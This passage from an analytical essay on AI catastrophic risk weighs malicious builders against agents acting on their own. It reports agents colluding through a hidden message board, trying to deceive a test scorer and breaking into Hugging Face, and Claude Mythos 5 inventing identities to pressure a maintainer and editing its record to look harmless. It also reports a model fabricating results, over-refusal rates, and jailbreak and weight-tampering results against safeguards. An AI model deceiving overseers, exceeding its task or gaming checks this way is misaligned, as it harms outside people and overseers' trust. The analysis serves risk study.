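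The number of people with access, N, is also the number that can change fastest. A single release could raise it from a few dozen to millions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a research team that releases an AI system with biological skills because it could speed up research and save lives. If someone then uses the system to develop a weapon, the team can't undo the release.

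Malicious people are only part of the total risk. In his FAQ, Bengio asks experts to estimate four probabilities: that a midsize company will be able to afford to build superhuman AI within ten years (A), that someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal (B), that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences will protect us (D). The risk is then

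A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D)

With invented values of 50% each for A, B and C and 80% for D, the risk is 7.5%. If nobody ever gave the AI a catastrophic goal on purpose, B would be zero and the risk would still be 5%.

### Competence, leaks and deterrence

The 1% chance of success in the example has to apply to the people willing to try, who may be much less capable than the average user. Aum's failures support this. Its biological programme had millions of dollars and a leader who had done doctoral research in virology, yet Bleek thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped it even if it had overcome one. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. An agent on a computer can supply knowledge and patience but not hands-on skill. Incompetence is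 therefore better protection against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

Who is most likely to succeed also depends on how many steps an attack takes. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. When there are many steps, the most likely attacker is a powerful one, such as a government, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, a successful attack by a weak attacker quickly becomes more likely. For example, suppose one strong attacker succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and each of 1,000 weak attackers succeeds 30% of the time. If an attack takes ten steps, the strong attacker has a 35% chance of success, and the weak ones together can expect about 0.006 successes. If it takes three steps, the strong attacker's chance rises to 73%, but the weak ones can expect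 27 successes. An agent that performs some of the steps well leaves its owner fewer to complete, so it helps weak attackers most.

As long as building a harmful agent takes a long chain of steps, governments and organised groups deserve more attention than they usually get. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that people who work on AI and pandemics focus too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist".

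A group's plans can also leak. Aum killed a member who tried to leave after his best friend died in the cult's care. A leak helps only if someone follows it up. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a building where Aum was spraying anthrax, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. Agents could make leaks rarer, because someone who uses them instead of accomplices has fewer people who might go to the police. The agents could still refuse to help, as one did when ChaosGPT tried to recruit it.

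Deterrence had some effect even on Aum. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it didn't revive the biological programme until 1992. But Bleek also thinks that getting away with its earlier crimes emboldened it. People in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are by definition willing to suffer great harm themselves, so the prospect of failure may deter them more than prison, whereas a fraudster has more to lose and is easier to deter.

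Finally, the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be. If all ten willing people use the same model and need it to find the same kind of weakness, they may all fail or all succeed. In the extreme case, the yearly chance of any success falls from 10% to 1%, but a success means ten catastrophes at once, so the average number of successes stays the same. One attempt can also lead to others. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, the idea would be familiar everywhere and more people would act on it. A first success with a harmful agent could likewise increase the number of willing people, although governments would try much harder to stop them.

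## Whether the danger comes from the human or from the agent

The access calculation counts only people who want to cause a catastrophe, so it leaves out unintended harm and assumes that the danger comes from people. If that were right, a person-like agent would be only as dangerous as whoever gave it its goals, and society could concentrate on keeping such agents away from dangerous people. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 test this claim fairly well, because malicious people directed some of the agents involved but not others.

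### Three views

Yampolskiy comes close to the view that people are the danger, since he considers AI that someone deliberately made malevolent the most dangerous type, but he also worries about accidents. The view that only people are the danger is mostly a common intuition that a machine does what its user makes it do. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) observes that people who are used to controlling technology often find it hard to believe that humans could lose that control.

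Others think the danger lies in the agent, because it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Nielsen names Bostrom, Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo among the influential writers who have made this argument. A common summary is that humans should be wary of creating more capable successors, just as chimpanzees should be wary of humans. Such an agent might gradually take control and use the Earth for its own ends, harming people without malice.

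Nielsen thinks the basic problem is the power that superintelligent machines would confer, whether people or runaway machines use it. In *Which Future?* (2026), he calls loss of control "a special case of too much concentrated destructive power".

These views lead to different priorities. Someone who thinks the danger comes from people will want to screen users and punish criminals, while someone who thinks it comes from agents will work on alignment or, as Bengio proposes, build AI without goals. Nielsen wants more work on making the world outside the AI harder to damage.

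### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence to design a virus. One developer may train its system to refuse, but Nielsen argues that others will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge elsewhere. He thinks armies and many open-source groups are unlikely to accept a system that hides dangerous truths from them. He adds that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while what counts as acceptable help depends on shifting social agreement. He concludes that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than restricted ones.

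Nielsen thinks the deeper problem is that the same understanding produces both benefits and weapons. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, much of modern molecular biology, and the nuclear bomb. Designers of gene therapies have to learn to control how a virus evades the immune system, and someone else could use that knowledge to make a virus more harmful.

This argument applies to Scientist AI. Nielsen would presumably accept that a system without goals won't go rogue, but the system would still give its users the kind of understanding that worries him.

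Nielsen also thinks alignment work can backfire. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped set off a race to build more powerful AI. He thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong. The strength of this charge depends on what would have happened without their work. If companies would have found another way to make chatbots presentable a year later, alignment researchers sped up the race by only about a year.

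In the 2026 essay, Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches "safe". Societies prevent fires with better materials, building codes and alarms, not by putting guardrails on matches. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

The comparison with fire works well for both arson and carelessness, since a sprinkler works no matter who started the fire. But a match never lights itself or looks for something to burn. If agents sometimes cause harm on their own initiative, their behaviour matters as well as their power, and making an agent safer is worth more than making a match safer. Nielsen accepts that societies need both kinds of protection, but he treats the agent's behaviour as secondary.

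Nuclear weapons also show that power alone doesn't determine what happens. By 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nielsen regards this as a reprieve that may not last, and he credits two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, with each preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange. If he is right about them, who was in charge of the weapons mattered a great deal.

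### When people supplied the aim

The best-documented case of people directing agents to do harm is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

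People chose the targets, decided which stolen data to keep, and approved each major step, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At its busiest, it made several requests a second, far faster than any person could.

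The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The spies therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Current models are much better, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. Its report does not set out the evidence that a state was behind the campaign. But it is fairly clear from the requests that humans chose the purpose and had the model do most of the work. Without the model, a state's hackers could presumably still have spied on these organisations, but they would have had to use more staff or pick fewer targets.

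The September campaign was larger than the intrusions that Anthropic had identified in June 2025 and called "vibe hacking", but people intervened in it much less often. In the earlier intrusions, people still directed the work closely.

The September group relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools, and its own software mainly connected those tools to the model. Anthropic concludes that groups with less experience and fewer resources may now be able to carry out large attacks, and it expects the techniques to spread. If so, more people could do this kind of harm without anyone becoming more malicious.

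The June and September operations both support the view that people are the danger, but neither involved an artificial person. The agents were mostly obedient tools, which is what most malicious builders would want.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, though no one had told them to. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible to complete.

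METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. One agent's private reasoning read, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Between 8 and 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

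At first the agents mostly asked one another for help. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had a universal way to cheat. But they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag and reject any agent that had cheated, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the records. About 700 of them eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, which METR thinks they carried out mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

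The attack seems to have been unnecessary. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included the check the agents were worried about, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first evening.

The agents cooperated much as people do. One coordinated the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of them. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the group. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one refused because it had concluded that the activity was malicious.

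METR's findings have some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

### The Mythos 5 test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found that agents it was testing had targeted real people. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

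In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but noted that several cases came close to causing harm.

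Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but the institute hadn't told it not to either, because it hadn't thought this necessary with models that developers had trained to behave well. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the agent believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

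In October the institute published experiments that recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often convinced itself, with bad arguments, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent. So the agent's false belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully excuse its behaviour.

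### What the accidents imply

The July incidents show that the danger doesn't come only from malicious people. OpenAI and UK AISI wanted to measure what their agents could do, and neither wanted anyone outside the test attacked.

UK AISI's test also comes close to an experiment on the question, because the same organisation gave different models the same kind of task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5, one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models together. If only the operator mattered, the rates should have been similar. The comparison is rough, because some runs had faulty instructions and the nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Järviniemi and colleagues got similar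 results from other companies' models in their simulations, so the problem isn't limited to Mythos 5.

The incidents don't fully support the view that the danger comes from an agent's own goals. The agents were trying to complete exercises that people had given them, but they did so in ways nobody intended. Anthropic interprets the MJ Rathbun case similarly, as an agent's attempt to coerce a maintainer into accepting its code. These cases show that an agent can deceive people and invent identities because deception looks useful for an ordinary task, even if hostility isn't its goal. They are not evidence that an agent has wanted to rule the world.

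Such behaviour also seems to be uncommon so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search relied partly on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. Even so, outside hacking tests, agents rarely seem to do serious harm that nobody wanted, whereas criminals try to do harm every day.

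Someone who thinks people are the danger could reply that people were also at fault in July. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents involved different failures, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. This is a fair criticism of the organisations. But if carelessness counts, then people are to blame for almost every industrial accident, and the claim is no longer a reason to worry about malicious builders in particular. Preventing carelessness also takes different rules from preventing deliberate harm.

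The accidents also suggest that a malicious builder wouldn't have to teach an agent persistence or deceit. The agents in July invented identities, recruited one another and kept going for days, all to pass a test. Someone who wanted an agent to behave this way towards a chosen victim would still have to overcome any training to refuse.

### The bad principal problem

Making agents more obedient is the obvious remedy when they do harm by not following their operators' intentions, but it also makes them more useful to operators with bad intentions. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the bad principal problem. A principal is someone who delegates work to another, here the person or organisation whose intentions the AI follows. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses an AI aligned with it for mass surveillance.

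Obedience makes an AI better at doing what a malicious principal wants and safer for the principal to use. A dictator, for example, might hesitate to give weapons to an agent that could turn them against him.

| | AI follows the operator's intentions | AI does not reliably follow them |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator means well** | Useful work, with some harm from the operator's own mistakes | Accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face |
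| **Operator means harm** | Efficient misuse, such as spying on 30 organisations at once | Less harm than the operator wants if the AI refuses or fails, more if he can't stop it |

Making agents more obedient moves every operator towards the left-hand column. This is good for everyone in the top row and often bad for the victims of people in the bottom row. The spies who used Claude were between the two columns, because the model mostly did what they wanted but also made up results.

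Guest and colleagues limit the bad principal problem to cases where the principal is malicious. When a company offers a chatbot to the public, the company is the principal, and a customer who wants a weapon is only a user. Aligning the chatbot more closely with the company makes misuse less likely, since the company doesn't want it to help the customer get a weapon. By this definition, the 2025 spying campaign was not an example of the problem, because the spies were users and Anthropic wanted its model to refuse them.

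It can matter a great deal whether an AI follows its developer or its user. OpenAI first trained its 2023 model GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later trained it to avoid harm. Guest and colleagues recount how a tester posed to the early version as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. OpenAI never intended to release this version. But a malicious builder who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can try to retrain it to follow him, and if he succeeds, he becomes its principal.

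### How much obedience is worth

A simple calculation shows when more obedience reduces harm overall. Let m be the share of operators who are malicious and d the chance that an agent disobeys. Let A be the average harm when an agent disobeys a well-meaning operator, and M the average harm when it obeys a malicious one. Assume that an agent that disobeys a malicious operator does no harm. Then

expected harm per operator = (1 − m) × d × A + m × (1 − d) × M

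Reducing d makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total falls as long as

M / A < (1 − m) / m

For example, if one operator in 1,000 is malicious, making agents more obedient reduces harm unless an obedient agent with a malicious operator does at least 999 times as much damage as a disobedient agent with a well-meaning operator.

For ordinary crime, the condition probably holds. A fraudster's agent might do 50 times as much damage as an office agent that deletes the wrong files, but it is very unlikely to do 999 times as much. For catastrophe, whether the condition holds depends on how bad accidents can get. If the worst accident costs a company a week's work, someone who uses an obedient agent to kill millions could easily do more than 999 times as much harm. But if a runaway agent could also kill millions, A and M are about equal, and more obedience reduces harm as long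 as most operators mean well.

The first two views therefore disagree partly about A. Bostrom and Russell think accidents could be as bad as anything a murderer could plan, so they have good reason to value control. Someone who thinks agents can only cause minor accidents should worry more about obedient agents in the wrong hands.

The calculation leaves out the harm an agent can do when it disobeys a malicious operator. For example, it might attack ten cities when told to attack one. Including such cases would strengthen the argument for obedience.

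### Would an agent that refuses be safer?

The formula uses the same chance of disobedience for every operator, but an agent with good values would ideally disobey only malicious ones. It would help a hospital with its records and refuse to help a man ruin his former business partner. If developers could build such an agent reliably, it would be safer than an obedient one in both rows of the table.

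People already provide this kind of protection. A dictator needs soldiers and clerks, and some of them may refuse. Aum Shinrikyo had to find members who were willing to release sarin. Obedient agents could remove the need for such people. An early example in Nielsen's essays is the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which would have launched nuclear missiles automatically if an attack had killed the country's leaders, and which could not have reconsidered as Arkhipov or Petrov could.

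However, the evidence from real agents is discouraging. Developers had trained Claude extensively to avoid harm, but the spies in 2025 misled it about the purpose of its work. An agent can refuse to help with a crime only if it recognises the crime, and a builder who controls everything the agent sees can often hide it. The Mythos 5 experiments show a more basic weakness. The model could state that an attack would hurt real people and still carry it out, so the values a model expresses in conversation don't guarantee that it will behave well during a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often in UK AISI's simulations, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much they had really improved.

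Refusal also harms honest users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and an agent refuses 99% of malicious requests and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 99 malicious ones and 999 honest ones, so about 91% of its refusals would be mistakes. Security testers would suffer most, because much of their work looks like an attack, and some would switch to a model that refuses less.

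How much control people lose when an agent refuses depends on what it does next. If it only stops working, its operator can still switch it off, retrain it or use something else, so people lose very little control. But the protection is also limited, because a malicious builder can look for a more obedient agent.

An agent that goes further, by hiding from its builder, reporting him to the police or preventing him from switching it off, might protect his victims much better, but only if it was right about him. If it mistook a police investigation for a stalking campaign, the officers in charge could not correct it or tell it apart from an agent out of control. The character file for the agent MJ Rathbun had an instruction not to stand down if it was right, and the agent was wrong about Scott Shambaugh. A company might also run the same model in a million places, and one mistaken principle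 would then cause the same mistake in all of them, whereas human officials at least tend to make different mistakes.

Someone also has to choose the agents' values. If one company's agents did most of the world's work and refused whatever the company considered wrong, it could decide what governments, businesses and private citizens were able to do. This would prevent many crimes, but it would also give a few people in the company the kind of concentrated power that Nielsen fears. The agents would offer no protection if those people were malicious.

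## Safeguards inside the model and whether they last

Premise 4 is that prevention and defence will not stop every attempt before it does serious harm. Prevention can begin with the model, since a builder's plan fails if the model refuses to carry it out or lacks the knowledge to do so. Developers can bring this about in several ways, and how well each works depends largely on who controls the model afterwards.

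### How the safeguards work

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a typical version. The company fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning about what company policy prohibits, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to make it better at telling them apart. The method depends on the model being able to recognise harm and on nobody retraining it.

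A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what goes into the main model or comes out of it. xAI uses one to block requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. A filter can catch requests that refusal training misses, but it protects only copies of the model that run on computers the developer controls.

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text a model learns from. It depends on developers finding this material and on users not supplying it later.

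Some developers also try to train models so that their safeguards are hard to remove. Circuit breaking, for example, disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Researchers call a model tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive attempts to remove them through further training.

| Safeguard | What it affects | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | What the model is willing to do | Anyone with the weights can try to train it away |
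| Input and output filters | What reaches users | The filter stays with the developer |
| Data filtering | What the model knows | The gap remains until someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Tamper-resistant training | How hard the model is to retrain | The protection should remain, but has done poorly in tests |

### How often agents refuse

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism. Each task requires an agent to use several tools, such as a search engine and an email program, usually in a particular order. The tools are imitations, so the agent can't hurt anyone. The harm score gives partial credit when the agent completes only some of a task.

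An agent can get a low harm score because it refuses a task or because it isn't capable of doing it. To tell these apart, the researchers also wrote a harmless version of each task. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport, and the harmless one is to email a consulate about a lost passport.

In 2024 one leading model, Mistral Large 2, scored 82% on the malicious tasks and refused almost none of them. Later models generally do better, but they vary widely. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) ran 176 AgentHarm tasks, first as plain requests and then with a jailbreak, wording designed to get around refusals.

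| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 4% |
| GPT 5.2 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23% | 23% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 39% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 56% |

The lowest score on plain requests that Yildirim highlights was 5.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek 3.2, an open model, refused nearly half of the plain requests. With the jailbreak, it refused none and scored 85%, slightly higher than any model scored on the harmless versions of the tasks. It could already do the malicious tasks, and only its refusals had limited its score on the plain requests.

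Newer models from the leading companies can do much better. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took the harmful action in 0.0% of runs and GPT-6.1-sol in 3.6%. Ten configurations of other models averaged 54% on the medical tasks. However, a low rate can also mean an agent failed to finish the task. At high effort, GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in 0.2% of runs, but it ran out of steps in about 95% of them, mostly because it was stuck in a loop.

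Refusal training also works less well for agents than for chatbots. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of several thousand harmful requests in chat, but had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm. In a separate audit, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the model following such instructions better, which makes it a small example of the bad principal problem.

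AgentHarm's tasks are also easy to recognise as malicious. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of eight models on hacking challenges that target American infrastructure. Six refused 5% of the time or less, and Claude Opus 4.5 never refused, despite its low score on AgentHarm. The models probably refused so rarely because hacking, unlike ordering a forged passport, can be legitimate security work. A builder who can make a harmful project look legitimate may therefore get far fewer refusals than the AgentHarm scores suggest.

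Training a model to refuse more can make it refuse harmless requests too. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts in 55 of 60 runs, while DeepSeek R1 refused nothing in 180 runs that also included borderline prompts. The 60 runs used only 12 prompts, so the exact rate means little. But biologists, like security testers, may switch to a model that refuses less.

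### What a developer gains by keeping the weights

Suppose refusal training stops 90% of a malicious builder's attempts, and a filter stops 90% of the rest. One attempt in 100 then succeeds, so if he makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. However, the developer can see the user's failed attempts and may close the account long before the hundredth. If the user runs the model on his own computer, nobody else sees his failures, and he can try as often as he likes.

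Safeguards on hosted models can be fairly strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models' safeguards against high-risk misuse. Those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but the testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Every weakness they found was of a known type for which defences already exist, so the companies with weaker safeguards could catch up. Until they do, a malicious builder can choose one of the less protected models if it is capable enough for his purpose.

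### Retraining open-weight models

Earlier research showed that people can train away a released model's refusals, sometimes by accident while adapting it for harmless work. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how common this weakness is by subjecting 21 open-weight models, five with extra defences, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on whether it complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Their main results include only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%.

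All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. These models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, but larger models don't seem to be more resistant. In a preliminary test, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven training methods designed to resist tampering. None reliably withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. Two of the methods cut the general test scores of Llama models from around 40% to below 10%, yet the models' average harm score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Some methods helped against a much weaker attack, at best lowering one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. These defences might therefore stop a builder with little skill or patience.

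Claims for new defences need independent testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against tampering.

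These tests mostly measure what a model writes in answer to a question. A model that has lost its refusals may still be a poor agent. But refusals are not a reliable way to stop a builder who already has a capable open-weight agent.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might last longer than refusal training, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training text. A more selective version used a small classifier to check such documents before dropping any. Even with this check, filtering used less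 than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering didn't harm their general abilities. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models' resistance to learning it was substantial throughout, and lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

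O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a lot, because anyone able to run 100 could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think finding good training material would be the greater obstacle. The fairly harmless research dataset they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

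A filtered model knows less than an unfiltered one at release, but researchers disagree about how quickly someone can teach it what it missed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of filtering could vanish or reverse on the same models, although they limit this conclusion to their own runs and training budget.

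Filters are also becoming more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping the whole document wastes good text. Filtering individual tokens wastes less. It also becomes more effective as models get larger, according to *DETER* (2026), which proposes suppressing dangerous knowledge during training. But developers don't always filter for dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

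A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a scientific paper along with each question, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested held up when a model was both retrained and given the text.

This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can search for what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information by searching could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and work out what they imply together.

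A developer that keeps the weights private can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users a version of the filtered model that can access a database of sensitive research. The model could then help a virologist with a vaccine, but without the database it would lack the information needed to help other users with a weapon.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars and could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch.

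Researchers reduced a model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. It did about as well as o3 on tests from the non-profit SecureBio. The hacking version never did better than o3, and on simulated networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

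These results helped persuade OpenAI to release the model, but they are reassuring only about its abilities, because refusal training had failed completely as a safeguard. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological text in the training data, which made no clear difference. After similar retraining, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. Reducing the text on a subject is evidently a much weaker safeguard than removing it altogether, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

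Wallace and colleagues found that the hacking version failed mostly because it was a poor agent. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, and gave up too early on promising approaches. Such faults also annoy paying customers, so developers have since worked hard to correct them. The time horizons METR measures have grown so much since then that the 2025 result is weak evidence about an open-weight model released today.

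Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a new model only by how much it adds to the models already available. A series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers treat worst-case tests as necessary before releasing weights.

### Removing knowledge and removing agency

Data filtering seems to work for some kinds of content but not others. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data hasn't reliably produced models that resist tampering or refuse harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because a model learns them from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. General tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, don't depend on any particular fact.

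Planning and persistence are even harder to filter out. A model can learn a little about planning from almost any text in which somebody tries to do something, such as a recipe, a repair manual or a general's memoirs. Removing all such text would leave very little training data. Developers also deliberately train models in these skills because customers pay for them.

AgentHarm pairs malicious tasks with harmless versions, and the results show that both take the same skills. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless versions. For example, finding the right address and writing a suitable email take the same ability whether the email is to a forger or a consulate.

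How much harm filtering can prevent therefore depends on how much rare knowledge a crime requires. A biological attack requires a lot, so filtering can make success less likely for some of the people who would cause the most harm. Knowledge of hacking is harder to filter out because programmers need much of it to write and defend ordinary software. The man who wants to ruin his former business partner needs no rare knowledge. His agent has to search public records, write persuasively and keep going for months, and a developer could not stop it by removing any particular subject.

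### Can developers release a model that makes a poor agent?

A developer could try to make a model that loses its general ability when someone retrains it for harm, so that the altered model might be willing to help a criminal but too incompetent to do so. TamperBench includes one such method, called self-degraded defence. In tests on two instruction-following models, the average harm score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the score without the defence, even though Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that preserved general ability.

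Clumsy tampering can damage a model. In one case, retraining without regard for general ability cut a model's score on the general test from 59% to 18%. But a builder can check for such damage and try again. Even a perfect version of this defence would protect only against retraining, not against a builder who leaves the weights alone and gives the agent a goal it doesn't recognise as harmful.

Developers could also release models before the training that makes them good agents. This would probably help more, because a malicious builder would have to do that training himself. The attacker in Wallace and colleagues' study added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability even with OpenAI's own methods, although this was partly because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. But honest users would also get a poor agent, and many would choose a competitor's model. The builder would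 also have less to teach as models learn more about planning from text alone.

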